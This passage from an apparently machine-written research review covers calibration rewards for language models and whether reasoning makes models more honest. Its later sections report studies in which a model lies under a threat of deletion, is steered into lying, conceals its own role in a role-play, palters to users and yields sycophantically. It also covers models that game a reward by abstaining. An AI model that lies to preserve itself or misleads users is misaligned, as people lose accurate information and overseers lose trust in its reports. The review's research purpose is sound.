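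In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) train a model to add "sure" or "unsure" to each answer, and count "unsure" as an abstention. The model answers each question ten times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing. The model earns a reward for saying "sure" if the answer's group has at least five members, or for saying "unsure" if it has fewer. Right answers earn a separate reward. Because the confidence reward depends on agreement, a model that keeps making the same mistake can still earn it by saying "sure".

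An and Xu tested Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries not used in the training. It scored higher than the other methods on a combined measure of keeping right answers and withholding wrong ones. But the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 37.1% to 21.7%, presumably because it marked many right answers "unsure".

### What outcome rewards do to confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode on mathematics with an outcome reward. Its average accuracy on five tests rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. On the 2024 AIME, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They calculated confidence from the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens, not from a number that it stated.

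They measure overconfidence with positive calibration error (PCE), which adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy as ECE does, but only over groups of answers where confidence is higher than accuracy. Average PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362, which they present as evidence that outcome rewards damage calibration.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. As Ma and colleagues define it, PCE leaves out some of the gaps that ECE counts, so it can never exceed ECE. Yet the trained model's reported PCE is higher than its ECE, which fell from 0.311 to about 0.25. They may have averaged over the overconfident answers alone, in which case the confidence on those answers was further off after training, although calibration as a whole improved. When the model stated its confidence in words, PCE fell from 0.426 to 0.363. The model did get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of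 its stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance.

Tasks the model wasn't trained on provide clearer evidence, because accuracy changes less on them. After Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with an outcome reward, its accuracy on six other sets of questions was almost unchanged (53.3% before and 53.9% after), but its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The trained model gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% to 100%. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger rise in ECE for a 7B model from Cohere. Outcome training on mathematics raised the model's accuracy on GPQA from 35.7% to 38.6%, and its ECE from 0.419 to 0.609.

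### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after its answer. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 10% confidence, the rewards are 0.19 and −0.01.

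If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

In the last form, stating any confidence other than *p* loses (*q* − *p*)², so the best choice is *q* = *p*. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 if the model states 70% and 0.43 if it states 95%. A score like this, for which the true chance is always the best number to give, is called a proper scoring rule.

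If the model states the confidence that maximizes its expected reward, that reward is *p*², where *p* is the chance that its answer is right. The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It can't gain by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and giving it 0% confidence, because that earns 0.

Tan and colleagues showed that rewards of this kind are mixtures of threshold penalties. Suppose a program picks a threshold *t* at random after the model has stated *q*. If *q* is below *t*, the model counts as having abstained. Otherwise a right answer earns 2(1 − *t*) and a wrong one loses 2*t*, the same ratio as before. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one loses *q*², as in RLCR. So stating 70% is equivalent to answering at every threshold below 70% and abstaining at every threshold above it.

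### When a surely wrong answer earns more

Not every proper scoring rule can take the place of the Brier score. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it has no upper limit on what a confident error costs. With this score, a right answer earns 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one earns ln(1 − *q*). The best confidence is again *q* = *p*, and the expected reward is then

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

A surely wrong answer with 0% confidence still earns 0, since ln 1 = 0. An honest attempt now earns less than that unless *p* is above about 0.65:

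| Chance of being right | Expected reward, Brier score | Expected reward, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Damani and colleagues tested this with a prediction task. Five options had hidden probabilities, and the model saw up to five random draws before it predicted the next one. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, and state 0% confidence. After training with the Brier score, Qwen2.5-7B predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic score, it answered −1 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but an accuracy of 0.

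The logarithmic score did not cause such a collapse when Damani and colleagues used it on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But Tan and colleagues did find the problem with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on ordinary questions from a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed. They also tried doubling the weight of the Brier score, which makes an honest attempt worthwhile only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being correct.

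| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double Brier weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The two rewards with a threshold lowered accuracy most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, where an honest attempt was least likely to be worthwhile. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The stated confidence is accurate, so this is not dishonest, but the model is in effect abstaining at a threshold that nobody chose. Cutting the weight of the logarithmic score to about a fifth removed the incentive to abstain except on questions the model had almost no chance of answering correctly, and accuracy stayed close to that of the outcome reward.

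The reward needs a correctness term. When Damani et al. and Tan et al. rewarded only calibration, accuracy fell to about zero, even with the Brier score.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on either HotpotQA or mathematics. After answering, the model wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer and then stated its confidence. The next table compares RLCR with the outcome reward on the kind of question used in training and on five or six other sets of questions.

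| Training | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, outcome reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

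On familiar questions, RLCR made the models' stated confidence much more accurate and lowered the accuracy of their answers by less than a point. AUROC also rose, so RLCR did more than lower every confidence score. The outcome-trained models' confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

On unfamiliar questions the ECE also roughly halved but remained high. Damani and colleagues sampled several different answers to the same question. Only one could be right, so the confidences should have added up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other tasks.

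One alternative is to leave the answering model alone and train a second model to predict when the first is right. On HotpotQA such a predictor did almost as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07. On unfamiliar questions it did worse, with an AUROC of 0.58 compared with RLCR's 0.68. This approach also requires running two large models.

Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and it used less than half as many tokens. Adding an analysis to the outcome-trained model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. These results agree with earlier experiments, which found that considering alternatives improves calibration even without special training, but the effect of the reward was several times larger.

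Before the reinforcement learning on mathematics, Damani and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar questions to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. A sentence in the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so the model had kept most of the ability it seemed to have lost.

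### Training the reasoning and the confidence separately

RLCR's single reward affects every token in the trajectory, including the reasoning, so a badly chosen confidence can discourage good reasoning. Suppose four attempts at a question are all right. Three state 90% confidence and earn 0.99, and one states 30% and earns 0.51. Because 0.51 is below the average, training makes that entire attempt less likely, although its reasoning was sound. If all four are wrong, and one states 10% while the others state 90%, training makes the reasoning in the 10% attempt more likely, even though it led to a wrong answer.

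Ma and colleagues reported that RLCR reduced accuracy more than Damani and colleagues had found. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B got 40.0% right after outcome training and 32.8% after RLCR, a difference of about two problems. Across five mathematics tests, the RLCR model scored 56.5%. The outcome-trained model scored 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence and 60.4% when it did not, so the loss is 0.9 or 3.9 points depending on the comparison.

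Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) applies a reward for correctness to the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward for calibration to the tokens that state the model's confidence. It reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. Keeping the same rewards but removing the separation lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258.

Ma and colleagues also argue mathematically that the two goals conflict. In an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy tend to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. But their proof assumes that confidence is tied to the probabilities of whole responses, and a stated confidence number can change independently of those. Damani and colleagues proved that the best possible model under RLCR is both accurate and calibrated, so the goals conflict during training but not at its optimum.

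The choice of reward can still matter in practice. One reward that Tan and colleagues tested meets all their mathematical conditions and penalizes overconfidence more heavily than RLCR does. It lowered accuracy on the easier problems in a difficult mathematics set from 53% to 33%, although it gave the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

DCPO can reward overconfidence. It rewards a model for stating a confidence close to a target that combines the success rate over the whole group of attempts with the correctness of this one answer. The reward uses the absolute difference, which, as Tan and colleagues note, is not a proper score. Suppose 70% of attempts succeed, the two parts of the target have equal weight, and the model cannot tell which attempts are right. The target is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average difference is smallest at the more common target,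 so the model earns the most reward by stating 85% confidence instead of 70%.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

DCPO's mixed target combines two different estimates in one number. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate whether it is likely to solve the problem, while afterwards it can estimate whether its answer is right. CALIBER, a method from Finlay and colleagues, has the model state its confidence at both points and trains each estimate on its own target.

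If 4 of 16 attempts at a question are correct, the target for the confidence before reasoning is 0.25 in all 16. The target for the confidence after reasoning is 1 in the 4 correct attempts and 0 in the other 12. The reward adds the Brier scores of both confidence values to the reward for a correct answer.

Training both numbers from the start did not work. Confidence before reasoning barely varied between attempts at the same question, so it had little effect on their relative rewards, and the model soon used only a few values. Finlay and colleagues solved this by training only the confidence before reasoning for the first 400 of 500 steps in the 7B model and the first 100 steps in a 30B model.

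A related problem is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce low confidence if the model sometimes states it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first fine-tuning the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. The model learns to give low confidence to wrong answers without imitating the reasoning that led to them. The fine-tuning improved five methods that reward calibration and did not reduce accuracy.

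In the 7B model, CALIBER lowered ECE on familiar mathematics problems to 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR and 0.211 for the outcome reward. Accuracy was 78.0%, 78.6% and 78.9%, respectively. In the 30B model, CALIBER and RLCR had nearly equal ECE, at 0.022 and 0.029. A method that trained only the confidence stated before reasoning reached 0.023, but it gave almost every problem the same confidence, and its AUROC was 0.508.

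CALIBER's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar questions. On GPQA, the 30B model's ECE was 0.025 with CALIBER and 0.130 with RLCR. Its accuracy was 59.9% with the outcome reward, 58.0% with CALIBER and 42.8% with RLCR.

To test whether the targets matter, Finlay and colleagues swapped them. The swap raised ECE on all three unfamiliar sets in both models, for example from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA in the 30B model. But in that model the swapped version trained for 400 steps in its first stage instead of 100, so the schedule may explain part of the difference. In the 7B model, where the schedules had the same lengths, the swap made almost no difference on familiar problems and raised ECE on GPQA from 0.093 to 0.123.

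Comparing the two numbers also shows how much a model learns about its answer by reasoning. On unfamiliar questions, reasoning moved the 7B model's confidence slightly in the right direction. Confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

### Confidence in the reasoning itself

A right answer can rest on faulty reasoning, and RLCR rewards high confidence in it anyway. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state a confidence *r* in its reasoning as well as a confidence *q* in its answer. They subtract a further penalty from RLCR's reward:

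$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \lambda_1 (q - r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_2\, r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The constants λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the strength of each part. A right answer earns the most when both confidence scores are high, and a wrong answer brings a larger penalty if the model gave its reasoning high confidence. The only check on the reasoning is whether the answer was right, so flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer by luck still earns the reward for high confidence.

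The penalty also changes the best confidence to state. If both constants equal λ and the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at

$$r = pq, \qquad q = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda p(1-p)}$$

This *q* is below *p* unless the answer is certain to be right or wrong. With λ = 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 40%. The reward is therefore not strictly proper, although the model still earns more on average when it is more likely to be right.

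Lowering confidence this way could help on unfamiliar tasks, where models are usually overconfident, and Lee and Lee's results are consistent with that. Averaged over six unfamiliar sets, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was 0.16 with RL-ARC and 0.20 with RLCR. But AUROC was 0.54 with both, only slightly better than chance, so RL-ARC had lowered the model's confidence without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones. With only the penalty for wrong answers, ECE was 0.15, and with only the penalty for right answers it was 0.21. For the stronger Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC was better than RLCR on both measures, with an ECE of 0.17 compared with 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.66.

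### What better calibration costs in accuracy

The next table shows how each method's results differ from those of outcome training in the same study. All the models trained on problems from Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems. The results for unfamiliar questions are averages over three to six sets.

| Study and model | Method | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
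|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | −0.2 points | 0.26 → 0.10 | −1.6 points | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | RLCR | −0.7 | 0.16 → 0.03 | −6.2 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | CALIBER | −1.6 | 0.16 → 0.02 | −0.8 | 0.59 → 0.18 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | −2.0 | 0.40 → 0.22 | −1.6 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | −0.3 | 0.40 → 0.18 | −0.3 | 0.50 → 0.16 |
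| Lee and Lee, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | RLCR | −7.4 | 0.35 → 0.29 | +1.7 | 0.53 → 0.28 |
| Lee and Lee, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | RL-ARC | −2.8 | 0.35 → 0.25 | +2.8 | 0.53 → 0.19 |

Every method reduced ECE in every row. The drop in accuracy was usually below three points, but RLCR's ranged from almost nothing to more than seven. The later methods mostly reduced this drop, though each study ran its own version of RLCR, and authors may tune a rival method less carefully than their own. No study here compares all the later methods directly. Finlay and colleagues included a version of DCPO, but without its main idea, which is to train reasoning and confidence separately.

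All of these models are also small by current standards, with at most 30 billion parameters, and their reasoning was mostly short. Damani and colleagues limited reasoning to a few thousand tokens. It is still unclear whether the same rewards work as well over several turns of long reasoning.

### Questions unlike those in training

A proper scoring rule makes accurate confidence the best strategy only on the training questions. On those questions, a model can earn the full reward by learning which features of a problem predict a correct answer, such as a familiar format or a short calculation. The reward does not determine what confidence the model states when those features are missing or no longer predict a correct answer.

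A change in difficulty may be enough to worsen calibration. In Lee and Lee's results for Qwen2.5-7B, ECE was slightly higher on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. The familiar tasks included AIME problems, which are much harder than most problems in the training set.

SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts are even further from mathematics. CALIBER's 7B model answered only 5.0% of them correctly, with an ECE of 0.296. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 35%. The same calculation gives 84% for the outcome-trained model, so this is a large improvement, but the model's confidence was still about seven times its accuracy.

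## Does reasoning first make a model less likely to deceive?

A model with well-calibrated confidence can still mislead people. A company's instructions, a user's opinion or training on user ratings can each pull an answer away from what the model would say in a neutral setting. Studies disagree about whether reasoning first weakens that pull, partly because they count four different things as dishonesty. Suppose an assistant has the service record of a used car with a faulty gearbox:

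| What counts as dishonest | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommending deception | A seller asks whether to mention the gearbox, and the assistant advises saying nothing. |
| Stating what it does not believe | The assistant tells a buyer that the gearbox is sound, although it calls it faulty when asked neutrally. |
| Agreeing against its own judgment | A buyer says the gearbox is probably fine, and the assistant drops its own assessment and agrees. |
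| Speaking without regard for truth | The assistant praises the gearbox whatever the record contains. |

An assistant that advises a seller to say nothing may be completely open with the seller, in which case its advice is not a lie. An assistant that praises every gearbox may not be contradicting a belief either, because the record doesn't affect what it writes.

A model can also deceive without stating anything false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", which means misleading someone with true statements. All 50 benchmarks it surveys test fabrication, but only nine test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. If reasoning led models to replace false statements with misleading true ones, most of these benchmarks would show only an improvement.

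### Dilemmas in which honesty has a price

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning makes models more honest. The study gave models everyday dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option. In one, a manager praises the user for an analysis that a teammate produced. The user can accept the praise, or correct the manager and lose a raise of $1,000 to $100,000, depending on the version. Some dilemmas came from a new collection, DoubleBind, and others from an existing one, DailyDilemmas, to which Yuan and colleagues added similar penalties for honesty. People had labeled the options as honest or deceptive, but the models received them labeled only A and B, in random order.

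Yuan and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to each letter. The model either had to choose immediately or first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set limit. The main tests used versions of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Olmo 3 (7 billion) without special training to reason. They also tested reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, as well as Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

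When the models had to choose immediately, they preferred the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often as its downsides grew. Reasoning increased the probability of the honest option in all the model families, and longer reasoning generally increased it further. Reasoning did not help on every dilemma, and some choices changed from honest to deceptive. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, but its effort level hardly mattered.

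Reasoning increased honesty partly by weakening the models' tendency to prefer whichever option came last. Honesty therefore rose more when the deceptive option was last, but it also rose in nearly every comparison when the honest option was last.

### Do the arguments explain the choice?

Models might become more honest because they find good arguments for honesty. To test this, Yuan and colleagues took reasoning by Gemma 3 27B, half of it leading to honest choices and half to deceptive ones, and cut it off just before the decision. They then had Gemini 3 Flash predict the choice, using three different prompts as "raters". The raters recognized about 97% of the honest choices but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which Yuan and colleagues describe as no better than chance. The full set of predictions looks like this:

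| Choice that followed | Raters predicted honesty | Raters predicted deception |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 97% | 3% |
| Deceptive | 47% | 53% |

The raters predicted deception far more often when deception followed, and about 95% of their predictions of deception were right (53 of every 56). Raters who ignored the text would have predicted deception equally often in both rows, so the reasoning contained a good deal of information about the choice. But the raters expected honesty in nearly half of the cases that ended in deception. Yuan and colleagues note that the reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

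A second test used only the first 1,000 words, which sometimes included the decision. The raters recognized 70% of the deceptive choices for Gemma 3 27B, 73% for Olmo 3 7B and 81% for Qwen3 30B, and at least 93% of the honest choices for each model.

Yuan and colleagues also compared which dilemmas changed from a deceptive to an honest choice in each model. For any two models, the dilemmas that changed in both were on average only 17% of those that changed in at least one. They conclude that the effect depends more on the model's peculiarities than on the dilemma. But if each model could change only the 20% or so of its choices that were deceptive, two unrelated sets of changes would overlap by at most about 11% by this measure. Since the actual overlap was higher, the dilemma seems to matter somewhat.

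### Unstable answers need not become honest ones

Yuan and colleagues propose a geometric explanation in which the model's internal states are points in a space. Honest choices occupy large regions of this space, and deceptive choices occupy small islands. Reasoning moves the model through the space, and it is easier to leave an island by chance than to land on one.

Deceptive choices were less stable than honest ones. Rewording the dilemma, having the model reason again, and adding random noise to its internal activations while it reasoned each flipped deceptive choices to honest ones at a higher rate than honest choices to deceptive ones.

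For repeated reasoning, this difference follows from the fact that honest choices are more common. Suppose a model reasons twice about each of 100 dilemmas:

| First choice | Dilemmas | Flipped the second time | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Deceptive | 20 | 8 | 40% |

If a model makes 80 honest choices and 20 deceptive ones in each of two runs, deceptive choices flip at four times the rate of honest ones. When both runs use the same model and prompt, the numbers of flips in the two directions must be equal on average, so the less common choice has the higher flip rate. If the model had chosen deception 80% of the time, honest choices would have the higher rate. A higher flip rate for deceptive choices is therefore no evidence that reasoning makes a model more honest. It would be evidence if more choices changed from deceptive to honest than the reverse.

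Noise could produce such a shift because it changes the model. But without reasoning, noise mostly had no effect on which choices flipped. Yuan and colleagues suggest that adding noise only once was too little, since with reasoning they added it at every token.

Two other tests provide better evidence. In the first, Gemma 3 4B had to give an answer after every sentence of its reasoning. The sample contained equal numbers of changes toward honesty and toward deception, so honest outcomes were not more common. The model still gave honest answers for longer stretches than deceptive ones.

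In the second test, Yuan and colleagues took the internal states just before two choices of the same kind and moved step by step from one state to the other. If deceptive choices lie on separate islands, the probability of the choice should sometimes fall below 50% along the way. The table shows how often it stayed above 50% throughout:

| Model | Between honest choices | Between deceptive choices |
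|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% |

The islands are clear in Olmo and visible in the larger Gemma model, but the other two models show a small difference only after noise is added. Reasoning made those two models more honest as well, so the islands cannot fully explain the effect.

The request to reason may also affect the model's choice. In dilemmas where reasoning changed the choice, the change often came as soon as the prompt asked the model to deliberate. The model hadn't written anything yet, so neither its arguments nor a path through its internal states can explain those cases. Perhaps the request makes the model respond more like someone giving careful ethical advice.

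Choosing an option in a dilemma also differs from telling a lie. In one dilemma, a babysitter has given meat to a vegetarian couple's child and can either say that the child ate it or take the blame. Gemma 3 27B recommended taking the blame, mainly to protect the child. People had labeled this option deceptive, but the model openly explained that it was a lie, so it was not deceiving its user. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recommend something other than what it would do itself.

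### The comparison with people

Yuan and colleagues contrast their models with people, who they say become less honest when given time to deliberate. They cite *Does the truth come naturally* (Capraro, 2017), in which 1,013 people reported private information either within 5 seconds or after 30. The participants could gain by lying, and those under time pressure were more honest. *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game* (Capraro, Schulz and Rand, 2019) found the same with 1,389 people and a design that avoided confounds in earlier work.

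Other experiments found the opposite or no effect. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2013), in *Honesty requires time*, defend their finding that people cheat more under time pressure. In their two experiments, with only 72 participants each, people rolled a die under a cup and earned more for reporting a higher number. *Does Honesty Require Time* describes two replications, and in the first, with 428 people, time pressure did not increase cheating. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, ran a similar game online with 764 people. About 27% cheated under time pressure and 25% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

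So the evidence does not settle whether deliberation makes people less honest. The human and model tasks are also hard to compare. The participants could earn money by lying about something only they knew, while the models chose between options in a story and had nothing at stake. Someone with five seconds to answer may not notice that lying would earn them money, whereas the models' prompts stated both options.

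### How to tell a lie from a mistake

To identify a lie, researchers need to know what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, ask a model about the same fact with and without pressure to lie. They ask the neutral question three times and, for yes/no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another model then identifies the answer that each response commits to, and a program compares the answers. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, so it is true that the rate was above 5%:

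| Neutral answer | Statement under pressure | Accurate belief? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | Yes |

In the last row, the model's statement is true but still counts as a lie. Evasive responses and cases where the neutral answers are inconsistent do not count as lies.

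MASK has about 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists its six kinds of pressure, including requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods, supply false statistics and stand by an earlier false statement. None of the leading models in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of the examples. Across 27 models, training computation correlated positively with the accuracy of beliefs (0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60).

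The results do not isolate the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 lied in 42.9% of the examples, compared with 53.5% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company. But the two had different training, and R1 may have lied less because it was evasive more often. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini lied slightly more often (48.6%) than its non-reasoning model GPT-4o (44.5%). A direct test would run MASK on one model with reasoning on and off.

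MASK offers some evidence that a model's choices in dilemmas are related to how often it lies. Ren and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less, with a correlation of −0.52 over all the examples. But this comparison between models doesn't show that a model would lie less if reasoning changed its choices.

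### Agreeing with a wrong suggestion

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. Six models first answered questions without any suggestion. In a second version, the prompt added a different answer, either as the user's own guess or as the view of a Stanford professor. When a question had a right answer, the suggestion was always wrong. The models answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often they gave up a right answer for the suggested one, first without reasoning and then with it:

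| Model | User's guess | Professor's view |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% → 8.2% | 83.9% → 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% → 25.1% | 50.7% → 18.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% → 23.9% | 77.3% → 44.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% → 14.5% | 50.4% → 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% → 1.3% | 21.8% → 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% → 17.2% | 16.0% → 25.1% |

Reasoning made five of the six models less sycophantic, Qwen2.5-7B most of all. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, became more sycophantic, including when its original answer had been wrong. Because o3-mini reasons privately before every answer, its results only compare answers with and without written steps.

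A model that changes its answer may be doing so honestly because it treats a professor's view as evidence, and deferring to an expert is often reasonable. The evidence of dishonesty is stronger when the reasoning supports one answer and the model gives another. When three of the models reasoned and still gave the wrong suggested answer, Feng and colleagues most often found that the reasoning favored a different answer, or none, and the model then switched to the suggestion in its conclusion. Less often, the models made calculation errors or invented facts that supported the suggestion. On questions of opinion, they mostly listed points in favor of the suggested view and left out the drawbacks.

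Feng and colleagues call these justifications deceptive, but some may not be. Any argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake, and models also make mistakes when nobody has suggested an answer. Comparing these mistakes with those in wrong answers given without a suggestion would show how many the suggestion caused.

For the same three models, Feng and colleagues also estimated which answer the internal state favored at successive points in the reasoning. When a model kept its own answer without reasoning but adopted the suggested one after reasoning, its preference for the suggestion developed during the reasoning, so reasoning can create agreement as well as remove it. As with the dilemmas, asking for reasoning had an effect before the model wrote anything, in this case moving the internal preference away from the suggestion.

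### Misleading without lying

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for its truth. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, apply the idea to language models and define a Bullshit Index:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to a statement being true, *y* is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims the opposite, and *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many statements. A model that claims exactly what it believes has a correlation of 1 and an index of 0. A model that lies by always claiming the opposite of what it believes has a correlation of −1, but its index is also 0 because its beliefs still determine what it says. If a model's claims have nothing to do with its beliefs, the index is 1.

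Liang and colleagues also used the index to study reasoning, but their main results on reasoning concern the wording of responses. They gave models 2,400 scenarios in which an AI assistant advises a user, often about a product or service, and told the models either to respond directly or to reason first. Another model, o3-mini, checked the responses for four faults. Empty rhetoric sounds persuasive but has no substance. Paltering uses true statements to mislead, for example by citing a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks. Weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say", and unverified claims lack support.

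Reasoning consistently increased empty rhetoric and paltering, by 20.9 and 11.5 percentage points respectively in GPT-4o-mini. Weasel words became less common in most models, though not in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unverified claims rose by 16.4 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell in Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Telling GPT-4o-mini to serve a company's interests along with the user's increased paltering by 9.7 points, slightly less than reasoning did.

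The increase in paltering is probably worse for users than the increase in empty rhetoric. In a separate shopping simulation, paltering led to worse purchases, while empty rhetoric had no clear effect. Paltering did even more harm after the assistant was trained to satisfy users.

But these faults are hard to judge. Human raters agreed little, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The model used as judge matched the majority of raters 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of them agreed. Reasoning may also have made the responses longer, which could explain part of the increase because longer responses have more room for each fault.

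Reasoning could make a model more honest in dilemmas and also more likely to palter, or mislead with true statements, when it gives advice. A model can mislead by selecting facts when it writes a recommendation, but not when it only chooses between A and B. Reasoning may help it find more selling points as well as more relevant facts.

### Deception under threat or instruction

A model can also use its reasoning to lie. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, told QwQ-32B a fact and then had a user ask about it. In the prompt, they told the model that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth and would keep running if it lied. It lied at least 60% of the time on every set of facts. When they told it only that it could choose to lie or be honest, it never lied.

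Wang and colleagues then kept that neutral prompt but pushed the model's internal activations in a direction they had found by comparing responses with and without the threat. The model now lied 40% of the time. In one case, it recalled that Nestlé's headquarters are in Switzerland, took the neutral prompt as a hint that it should lie, and told the user that the headquarters were in Mexico. In other cases, the reasoning settled on an honest answer, but the final answer was still a lie.

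In a role-playing test, the model played a prison guard's assistant who secretly smuggled contraband. Its instructions were not to lie or hide the truth. When a user asked how inmates were getting drugs, the model reasoned that it could not mention its own part and then blamed gaps in the system.

Wang and colleagues did not test QwQ-32B without reasoning, so their results do not show that reasoning makes deception more likely. They show that a reasoning model can plan to deceive when a prompt or an intervention pushes it that way. The next table compares how strongly each study pushed its models:

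| Study | What encouraged deception | Effect of reasoning in the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Only the assistant's role, in the main comparison | More empty rhetoric and paltering |
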